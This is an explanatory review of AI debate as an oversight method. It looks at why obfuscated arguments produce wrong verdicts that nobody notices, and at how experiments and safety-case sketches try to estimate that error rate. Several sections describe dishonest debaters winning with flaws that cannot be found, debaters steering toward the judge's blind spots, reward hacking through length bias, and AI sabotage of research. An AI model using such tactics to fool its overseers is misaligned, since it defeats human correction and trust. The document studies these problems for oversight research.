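# Estimating how often AI debate reaches wrong verdicts that go unnoticed

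## How AI debate works and what an obfuscated argument is

AI debate is a proposed way of overseeing AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Developers can use the verdict to settle the question or to train the two systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since studied it with human debaters, with language models and as a problem in the theory of computation.

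Debate's developers found early on that a debater can sometimes support a false conclusion with an argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. This is called an obfuscated argument. The judge has no good ground for rejecting it, and the resulting wrong verdict looks just like a right one. Anyone who plans to rely on debate would want to know how often this happens.

### Why anyone wants it

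Training an AI system usually requires a person or program that can tell good output from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard this is. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate what to do. For others, a person cannot do the task but can recognise success, such as when a simulated robot does a backflip. In still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice without help.

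Rewarding such answers for how good they look is risky. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them missed the effect of a few key phrases. If an AI system drafted laws, expert lawyers would have to read every line of every draft to catch the same trick, so supervising even one training example would take a huge amount of work. Debate adds an equally skilled opponent whose task is to find such phrases and show them to the judge.

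### The game and the verdict

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end the judge picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. It does not stop just because the judge feels sure, since the judge might have felt sure after Bob proposed Bali and again after Alice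 raised the passport problem.

AI debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. If that is true, a system trained for long enough to win debates should end up telling the truth, because lying would make it lose. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical claim, which may be true in some settings and false in others.

Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a debate transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played well and raised the criticisms that mattered. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* notes that the two debaters are usually the same underlying system, prompted to argue against itself. This makes them evenly matched, but a flaw that one debater can't find will probably escape the other too.

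The 2018 paper includes a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, while the debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. On the other 11.1% of images, a liar who could pick any of the nine wrong digits won the debate.

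Debate results are usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer, right or wrong, and nobody opposes it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which people from New York University's debate team argued about a story that the judge could not read. A guessing judge would have been right half the time. Judges did significantly better after a debate than after a consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The speaker, who credits this experiment with introducing consultancy as a baseline, warns that it covered only one domain. The comparison measures how much an opponent helps the judge. An obfuscated argument can reduce that help, because an opponent who cannot point to the flaw can offer little beyond a denial.

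### Zooming in on one disputed step

Many true answers rest on arguments too long for any judge to read. Recursive debate deals with this by following a single line of dispute down to a question small enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large software change and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the first system responds by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

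In a simple mathematical model of debate, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about twenty rounds, a single number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and one easy test of whether that number is prime.

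Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can in this way get right answers to any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob always knows which half contains the false count, but real debaters may not.

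### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). Two debaters who understood a physics problem well argued before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful thought but little mathematics. One was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

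Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of the case. The team therefore required short claims and explicit objections, with one disputed claim carried into the next round and the verdict resting on the final round. They also added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate that does not know how the argument has gone since. With human debaters, a teammate can stand in for the copy. Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to change the meaning of a word partway through, and it seemed to help.

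These repairs left one problem. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so a debater could win with an argument too big for either side to check. This was the main finding of Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* in 2020. They wrote that a dishonest debater can often give an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps, only a few of them are wrong, and neither debater knows which. As far as they could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they had been studying. In their published examples, it was unclear at each early branching point which half held the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without examining every step.

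Irving and others had already pointed out in theory that the best reply in a debate might require an infeasible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano observed that this also happens when people debate in ordinary language, on questions that don't involve cryptography.

The evidence is thinner than the finding's later influence might suggest. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them. She said they had not robustly shown by experiment that the trick works, and that other people should not necessarily believe it on that basis. They also had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. "Often" is not quantified either, since the 2020 post does not report what share of debates such arguments won. The problem could also be worse than these debates showed, because an AI system might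 be better at making such arguments than people naturally are, as Barnes and Christiano's post notes in its comments.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the structure of the problem with RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. No one is known to be able to find those primes, but fast tests can show that the number is composite without revealing its factors.

The debate is about whether the number RSA-2048 is composite, meaning that it has a prime factor other than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a test identifies it as composite and a proof shows that the test is reliable. The proof consists of a lemma and a demonstration that the test is correct if the lemma is true.

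The dishonest debater says no and also offers two steps, claiming that no prime factor lies below some number X and that none lies above X. Together these steps imply the false conclusion, so at least one is false. Under the rules, the honest debater must now say which one. An honest debater who could reliably do this in every round as the range narrowed would find a factor of the number. Without that ability, the honest debater can truthfully say only that one of the two steps must be wrong.

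The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof of the test's reliability contains a mistake that is hard to find.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in an actual debate, because the two arguments look different. Finding a mistake in the proof, if there were one, would be much easier than finding a factor of RSA-2048. The honest debater might convince the judge of this, and then the opponent's failure to find a mistake would be evidence that the proof is sound, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would count for almost nothing. A judge could also learn to distrust arguments like the one about RSA-2048.

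The physics arguments have no such label and consist of ordinary-sounding claims about forces and water levels. They are long, and each depends on many steps all being right, but honest arguments can be like that too. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano laid out had reached around 30 steps with less than half of it written down. On its final steps, the two debaters' probabilities were at most four points apart (100% against 96%), which is a small difference for a lay judge to detect. An unnatural route to the conclusion isn't a reliable sign of obfuscation either, because an expert who reached the right answer by intuition has to build a longer argument for the judge. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might be suspicious of an argument that used forces where energy would be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looked like. The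 judge in a debate is normally in that second position.

### The same words from both sides

A judge can hear the same complaint about a sound argument and a flawed one. An honest debater might give a long argument for a true conclusion, and a dishonest opponent might insist that it contains a flaw but be unable to say where. If a dishonest debater instead gives an equally long argument for a false conclusion, an honest opponent might be right that it contains a flaw and still be unable to locate it.

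Checking a few steps of a long argument barely helps the judge. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be entirely sound or to have exactly one false step. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds them all correct. This would always happen if the argument were sound and 99% of the time if it were flawed, so the judge's confidence that it is sound rises only from 50% to about 50.3%. Reaching 95% would take roughly 950 checks, so the debate would save the judge almost no work.

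The honest debater can still win, but only by persuading the judge that the other side would have been able to point to a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano list the circumstances in which this fails. The claim may be false, the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from long experience with similar problems, which it can't turn into steps that a judge can check.

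Without that way out, a judge needs a policy for long arguments in which nobody can locate a flaw. Trusting them all lets obfuscated arguments through, and distrusting them all rejects true conclusions that have long proofs. Both policies produce verdict errors, meaning verdicts for the wrong answer. The transcript contains no sign of these errors, so debate records alone cannot establish how often they occur. An opponent who guesses which subclaim is flawed doesn't do much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if each round offers *q* subclaims and the debate lasts *d* rounds, random choice reaches a single flaw once in *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates. With four subclaims and five rounds, that is one debate in 1,024.

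Their own remedy for obfuscated arguments, prover-estimator debate, dates from 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem. One debater breaks the problem into subclaims, and the other only assigns a probability to each. The first must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction, so an argument whose flaw neither side can locate now loses. However, a true argument is sure to win only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps cannot greatly change its conclusion. Even then, the guarantee covers the debaters' incentives on average, not the correctness of every verdict.

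## What the error rate measures, and why debate records alone cannot reveal it

The error rate of a debate protocol is the share of its verdicts that favour the wrong answer. It has a definite value only for a specified set of questions, debaters and judge, at a specified stage of the debaters' training.

Figures for automatic checkers, the programs and AI models that grade an AI system's answers during training, show how much these choices matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the mistakes such checkers make. A single error rate would not describe one of the checkers, which had no reference answers to work from. It wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the system it graded became stronger.

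In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested one debate format with five pairings of a strong debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairings, judges were significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a debate than after a consultancy. In the other two, debate made no measurable difference.

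Some verdict errors are easy to find by rereading the transcript, such as those caused by the judge misreading a quotation or a debater getting a sum wrong. An undetected failure is a verdict error that nothing in the record reveals, so undetected failures are at most as common as verdict errors.

### Accepting a false answer and rejecting a true one

When two debaters defend rival answers and one of the answers is right, the judge can make only one kind of error, because choosing the wrong answer also means rejecting the right one. In many recent experiments, one system instead proposes an answer, another criticises it, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. The judge can then make two kinds of error: accepting a false answer (a false positive) or rejecting a true one (a false negative).

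The false positive rate is the share of false answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of true answers that the judge rejects. If *t* is the share of proposals that are true, then:

error rate = (1 − *t*) × false positive rate + *t* × false negative rate

If a judge always accepts 10% of false answers and rejects 5% of true ones, its error rate still depends on how many of the proposed answers are true. If 90% are true, the error rate is 5.5%, and about 1% of the accepted answers are false. If only 20% are true, the error rate is 9%, and about 30% of the accepted answers are false.

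In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that it cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the false negative rate stayed about the same. They regard false positives as worse for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

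That difference is not always decisive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled a common training method in which a system's answers to the same question compete for reward. In their model, the system improves whenever the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 100% and gets worse whenever they add up to more, so both rates count equally towards the direction of learning. Training with a judge that has a 30% false positive rate and a 40% false negative rate would still improve the system, only more slowly. In their programming experiments with error rates totalling 70%, as Gupta and Joshi report, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with no errors.

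This model treats errors as random, so every wrong answer has the same chance of going unnoticed. Errors can damage training far more if the system can learn which wrong answers go unnoticed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which randomly flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final maths score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the model's score on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

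The false positives that matter most are the ones a debater can learn to cause. If a debater can learn to produce obfuscated arguments whenever it has to defend a false answer, those arguments will affect training much as the word "python" did. A low overall error rate would then not be very reassuring, because training would make the debater use these winning arguments more often.

A critic can learn to cause false negatives too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model as both proposer and critic in debates about maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge favoured longer text. The two rates therefore need separate estimates.

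### The questions people ask and the questions debaters steer towards

People might answer nearly every question correctly without anyone knowing which ones they get wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) makes this explicit by assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, which sets how often each question comes up. He has in mind the small questions at the end of a recursive debate, where a single wrong answer can decide the whole dispute.

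Irving offers two candidates for μ. The natural distribution is, for example, the mix of questions people normally receive. The induced distribution is the mix that reaches the judge because of how trained debaters play. He thinks the two are very different. A debater gains whenever the judge makes a mistake in its favour, so training could concentrate debates on a strange set of questions that falls mostly inside the ε fraction.

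Suppose a judge gets 100 out of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate ε of 1%. If trained debaters steer 30% of their debates to questions like those 100, the judge will be wrong in at least 30% of debates. More generally, if no question is more than *k* times as common in debates as among ordinary questions, the judge's error rate in debates is at most *k* times ε. With an ε of 1%, this limit is 10% when *k* is 10 and 100% when *k* is 100, which rules out no error rate.

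Irving notes that developers can always find out the induced distribution by watching what trained debaters do. They may not know the natural distribution. With either distribution, the limit on errors is still an assumption, because seeing which questions come up doesn't show which of them the judge gets wrong.

A related difficulty arises even when a person questions a single AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the system's answers can influence which questions come next. Any limit on the chance of accepting a false claim therefore has to hold after every possible course of the conversation, not just for a fixed list of questions. In a debate, both debaters can influence the questions in this way.

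### Where a safety argument needs the number

In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, says developers usually train AI systems on tasks that have checkers, then use them on tasks that don't and hope it goes well. His team instead wants a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. He says the main claim of a safety case is that the system is safe to use over some distribution of problems.

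The team's worked example is Buhl, Pfau and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which describes a hypothetical AI system that does AI research inside a company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the system a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the datacentre. The main danger Buhl, Pfau and colleagues analyse is sabotage, such as faked data or false claims in the system's paper.

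The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When they play this way, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

In the sketch, ε is the share of the system's own answers and actions that are wrong, while in Irving's post it is the share of small questions that people get wrong. The sketch relies on people answering the small questions well, but a low error rate for people doesn't by itself imply a low error rate for the system.

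The fourth claim depends on the setting being low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most damage any one decision can do and *k* the number of decisions before the next round of training. The setting is low-stakes if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, over *T* decisions, the total loss might be limited to roughly ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*. The first term reflects the delay before training corrects new mistakes, and the second reflects the errors that remain after training. The second term is proportional to both ε′ and *T*, so it doubles when ε′ doubles and eventually outweighs the first as *T* grows.

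Because Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where the judging goes wrong or what would follow, they assume that every error does as much harm as possible, as though a highly capable adversary had chosen it. They then ask how many bad actions sabotage would require, and whether the system could take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions and sabotage requires 50 bad ones. At an error rate of 1%, the system would be expected to take 20 bad actions, and the argument may hold. At 5%, it would be expected to take 100, and the argument fails. Assuming the worst about each error therefore does not protect the argument if the error rate is underestimated.

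The error rate also leaves out questions on which the protocol gives no verdict. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that this protocol protects against obfuscated arguments only on stable problems, and according to Buhl and colleagues, it returns no answer to other questions. If it answered 400 of 1,000 questions and got eight wrong, its error rate would be 2%, but the other 600 would still need answers. A protocol could therefore have a low error rate and still be of little use on the questions people most want to ask.

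Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can check the system's answers directly. They hope to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as a far more thorough process that is impractical to run, and to show that the people judging the small questions are competent. Researchers could compare human verdicts with known answers in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, although the results might not carry over to other subjects. Where no answers are known, they could look for familiar biases, but they would miss unfamiliar ones. Buhl and colleagues add that it is hard to say how low systematic error must be, and they don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

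### Wei Dai's question

The protocol in Irving's post lets one debater, Bob, override the human's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. His opponent, Alice, can then win only if her argument would survive that many human errors. Anyone using the protocol has to choose ε.

Irving wrote that assumptions about people should be verifiable by experiment. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would verify them, objecting that for many of the questions people would need to answer, there is no source of true answers to compare theirs with.

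Irving replied that there were roughly two options. In some cases, more resources will bring more accurate answers, for instance from teams with more expertise and time. If developers can get such answers and know μ, though he said μ is hard to know, they can get "some purchase on ε". This would show how often ordinary judges differ from a careful team, but it would miss any error the team also makes.

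Irving's other option, which he said "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the protocol starts to interfere with useful work, and then lower it a little. A higher ε makes the protocol more cautious, since Bob can override more answers, so this gives developers as much protection as they can get while keeping the protocol usable. But it doesn't reveal how often people are wrong. If people err on 5% of questions and the protocol becomes unusable when ε exceeds 2%, developers would set ε below 2% and have no warning that it was too low.

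Dai also raised a doubt about relying on average error rates. In Dai's analogy, a judge can always say correctly whether a computer program will ever stop running, and the debate is about one particular program. Bob is allowed to override the judge on a tiny fraction of all programs. The programs that matter to the debate are also a tiny fraction, so Bob can override the judge on every one of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the judge's help. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, but it shows that a judge with a small average error rate over a very large set of questions can still be wrong on every question that matters to one dispute.

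Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a task beyond their skills, and many of those mistakes are more or less random. But someone being manipulated may make very predictable ones. A judge's error rate in a low-pressure trial may therefore be a poor estimate of their error rate against debaters trained to win.

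### Two worlds with the same records

A company might run 1,000 debates on questions that nobody can check independently, and record every statement, every verdict and the judge's stated confidence. Those records could be identical whether all 1,000 verdicts were right or 200 were wrong and the winner of each of those 200 debates had used an obfuscated argument.

The argument that these files cannot reveal the error rate has three steps:

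1. The files contain what the debaters and the judge said, but not the true answers to the questions.
2. For every debate that a dishonest debater wins with an obfuscated argument, an honest debater could have won a debate with the same record, since a sound argument can draw the same complaint about a flaw that nobody can locate.
3. A method that uses only the files must therefore give the same estimate in both worlds.

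An estimate of 0% would be 20 points too low in the world with 200 errors, and an estimate of 20% would be 20 points too high in the world with none. The best compromise, 10%, is off by 10 points in both. Holding a million debates wouldn't help, because the two worlds would still produce matching records.

The claim that the records are identical is the weak point. Barnes and Christiano make a slightly weaker claim about obfuscated arguments. They say that any step someone checks is correct in the honest argument and "almost always correct" in the dishonest one. An auditor could therefore look for the rare incorrect step in the dishonest argument.

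In a single debate, as with the 1,000-step argument earlier, the difference is nearly useless. If one step in 500 is false, 20 random checks will find it only 4% of the time. But an auditor who checks 20 steps in each of 1,000 debates will find, on average, eight false steps in the world with 200 errors and none in the other. Dividing eight by 4% gives 200, the actual number of errors. Random checks can thus estimate how common errors are without identifying most of them.

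This works only if the debaters write out all 500 steps, which recursive debate is meant to avoid. If the false step is in a part nobody opened, the two records can match word for word.

The auditor also has to be very good at telling false steps from sound ones. An auditor who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps would raise about 200 false alarms in 20,000 checks, in either world. Chance alone would typically shift that number by about 14, which would hide the eight real flaws. The accuracy needed is hard to achieve. Barnes and Christiano found that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final steps of their honest physics arguments, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

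Random checking is even less effective when arguments are long. If each obfuscated argument had one false step in ten million, an auditor would need about 50 million random checks to expect to find even one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checking can establish trust only in arguments that are small, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. They add that developers with enough computing power to check that many steps could skip the elaborate debate, have the debaters write out their whole arguments, and run a checker over them. Someone who only wants an error rate needs less checking, because fully checking a random sample of debates would be enough. But the auditor's judgement on each step is new evidence that the original record didn't contain.

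Debate records also can't give a reliable upper limit on undetected failures through the share of debates in which the loser insisted on a flaw but failed to locate it. A loser with the same blind spot as the winner may not suspect a flaw at all, so some failures could go uncounted. A debater who gains by sowing doubt also has reason to allege a hidden flaw every time, which would push the limit towards 100%.

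Verdicts can even look better as the answers get worse. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with no opponent to persuade a weaker judge, its reward kept rising after its accuracy on maths problems had begun to fall. They could see this only because they scored its answers against an answer key that they kept out of training. They note that without an answer key, nobody can tell when to stop training.

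Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving expect a similar effect in AI-generated safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. A record with fewer visible mistakes could mean that the system makes fewer mistakes, or that it makes the ones people miss.

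### Information from outside the record

Estimating the error rate therefore requires information that the debates don't supply. Researchers can hold debates on questions whose answers they already know, from an answer key or a program's output. They can also ask experts with more time or knowledge than the judge to answer the same questions, or plant a flaw in an argument and see whether the judge rejects it. Another method is to repeat a debate with the sides swapped. If the judge backs opposite answers, at least one verdict is wrong. This gives only a minimum error rate, because the judge can also choose the same wrong answer both times.

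Bowkis and colleagues recommend two kinds of test material for judgements that are hard to check. One is tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. The other is completed research whose results came out after the AI system's training data ends, so the researchers know the results but the system was not trained on them.

All of these methods measure some debates to draw conclusions about others. This requires a representativeness assumption, which is that the measured debates resemble the ones of interest in whatever respects affect the error rate. Maths problems with an answer key might be representative of other maths problems but still be a poor guide to whether judges can spot a misleading safety report.

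## Questions with verified answers

Researchers can estimate the error rate most directly by holding debates on questions whose answers they already know. They hide the answers from the judge and count the wrong verdicts.

Checking verdicts against an answer key catches errors even when the debate record looks sound. The resulting error count doesn't distinguish between causes, so a judge who misread a number and a judge who fell for an obfuscated argument each add one error.

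The estimate also depends on which test questions happen to be chosen. An estimate of 4% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 debates and about 4 points with 100. The margin accounts only for this chance variation, so it would be just as narrow if the test questions were much easier to judge than the ones developers care about.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text the judges could not read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information as the debaters, on subjects such as maths and coding, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

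### Programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all of which a computer can score. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and must then produce exactly the right grid.

In each debate, a proposer wrote an answer, and a critic running on the same model chose whether to agree with it. Both then made two rounds of speeches before the judge's verdict, and both systems could win. The proposer also defended its own answer in the consultancy condition. Judges saw the whole problem and the answer in both conditions.

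The table gives the results for all five pairings. The last column is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted after a debate, calculated from the published counts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Errors after consultancy | Errors after debate | Wrong answers accepted after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% / 65.2% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 33% |
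| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 30.3% | 19.3% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% / 59.0% | 18.1% | 16.9% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% / 52.0% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 43% |

Elasky and colleagues mainly scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles right answers and how well it handles wrong ones. Most of the proposed answers were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored well on plain accuracy. Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pairing and Gemini, and by 15.7 points for Claude. It made no measurable difference for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pairing, although the experiment could have missed gains of less than about 3 to 5 points.

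Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. False positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts, and by much more as a share of wrong answers. Judges in the larger Qwen pairing accepted about 60% of wrong programs after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. The overall error rate of 12.1% is lower than that mainly because about three-quarters of the programs were correct.

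The puzzle results also rest on few cases. Gemini's 8.3% is ten wrong verdicts in 120 debates, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

A judge's measured error rate depends partly on its prompt. Elasky and colleagues reran the larger Qwen pairing with a simpler prompt that no longer told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer. Debate's advantage over consultancy halved to 7.3 points, almost entirely because judges did better after a consultancy. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse after debates, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format.

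### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

In one debate that went well, the proposer had written a program to build a tree whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The program accepted some totals that no tree can have. When the judge saw only the program, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for a tree with *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1. The judge worked this out for itself, tried a case neither debater had mentioned, and rejected the program.

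In one debate, the gpt-oss judge accepted an incorrect program with a stated confidence of 99%. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but got the program's output wrong. The judge then described a special rule for handling 0 that the program did not contain.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and note whether judges did their own checking. The gpt-oss judge had done so for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16% to 31% with one. Judges in the pairings that benefited from debate did so for 78% to 100% of theirs in every condition. No person has verified these ratings. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues call the link between the critic's advantage and debate's benefit a hypothesis. They advise developers to measure the critic's advantage on a small sample of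 their own questions before relying on debate. That measurement requires knowing the answers to the sampled questions.

Critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of debates, depending on the pairing. These cases matter for counting undetected failures because both systems support the wrong answer and the record contains no objection. In the Gemini pairing, the critic and the judge each accepted a wrong answer in 8.3% of debates, which suggests that the judge's errors mostly occurred in the same debates as the critic's.

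These debates probably reveal little about obfuscated arguments. In the three pairings that benefited, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether or not the judge saw the speeches after the critic's opening. The outcome depended almost entirely on one short critique, which leaves little room for an argument too long to check. Elasky and colleagues also say that the theoretical analysis of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their format. Their error rates measure ordinary oversights by capable models, including some oversights that nobody in the debate noticed.

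### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true statement, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. The statements in one pair differed on whether the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022 or only the first petascale one, which would be a thousand times slower.

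Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the rival statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. In all, 507 people took part across five experiments, some of which tested consultancy or group discussion.

People who judged a debate alone improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, a statistically significant gain. People who questioned a single AI consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no better than guessing. Groups that voted after a debate, giving more weight to confident members, reached 65.3%.

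Debate helped, but the solo judges were still wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right after it. With that many people, the margin of error on the final figure is about 10 points either way, so the range includes 50%. The group also started below chance, so some of the rise could be a drift back towards it.

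AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% before debate to 20.2% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues caution that the judges had instructions both to keep their assigned view and to abandon it for strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

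### Questions the judge could already answer

The commercial AI judges were right at least 84% of the time before reading any of the debate. Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data. A judge that already knows an answer is hard to mislead about it, so questions like these can make the error rate look low.

Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80% of the test questions and always gets those right. On the other 20%, where it relies on the debate, it is wrong 40% of the time. The measured error rate is 8%. If developers use the same judge on questions where it knows none of the answers, the error rate will be 40%, even if the debates are just as good.

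Researchers can account for what the judge already knows by asking it each question before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, and reporting the error rate separately for the questions it got wrong. Elasky and colleagues measured how many problems each judge could solve alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles, while some judges solved more than half of the programming problems, so its results are less likely than theirs to depend on prior knowledge.

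Splitting the results leaves much less data. If a judge gets 85% of 1,000 questions right on its own, only 150 remain for estimating what happens when it doesn't know the answer. Those 150 questions may also be unusual in other ways, such as being badly worded.

### Questions with short refutations

Researchers tend to pick questions whose answers are easy to verify. A critic can often use the same easy check to win the debate. If a program fails on some input, the critic only needs to name the input, and the judge can trace what happens. If the proposer has misread a puzzle's rule, the critic can point to one square in an example that doesn't fit the proposer's reading.

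A safety argument or experimental design may be flawed without having one wrong step to point to. The flaw might be an assumption that affects every step a little, or evidence that somebody left out. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and puzzles because they could score the verdicts. They say it is an untested hypothesis that their findings carry over to subjects a program cannot check.

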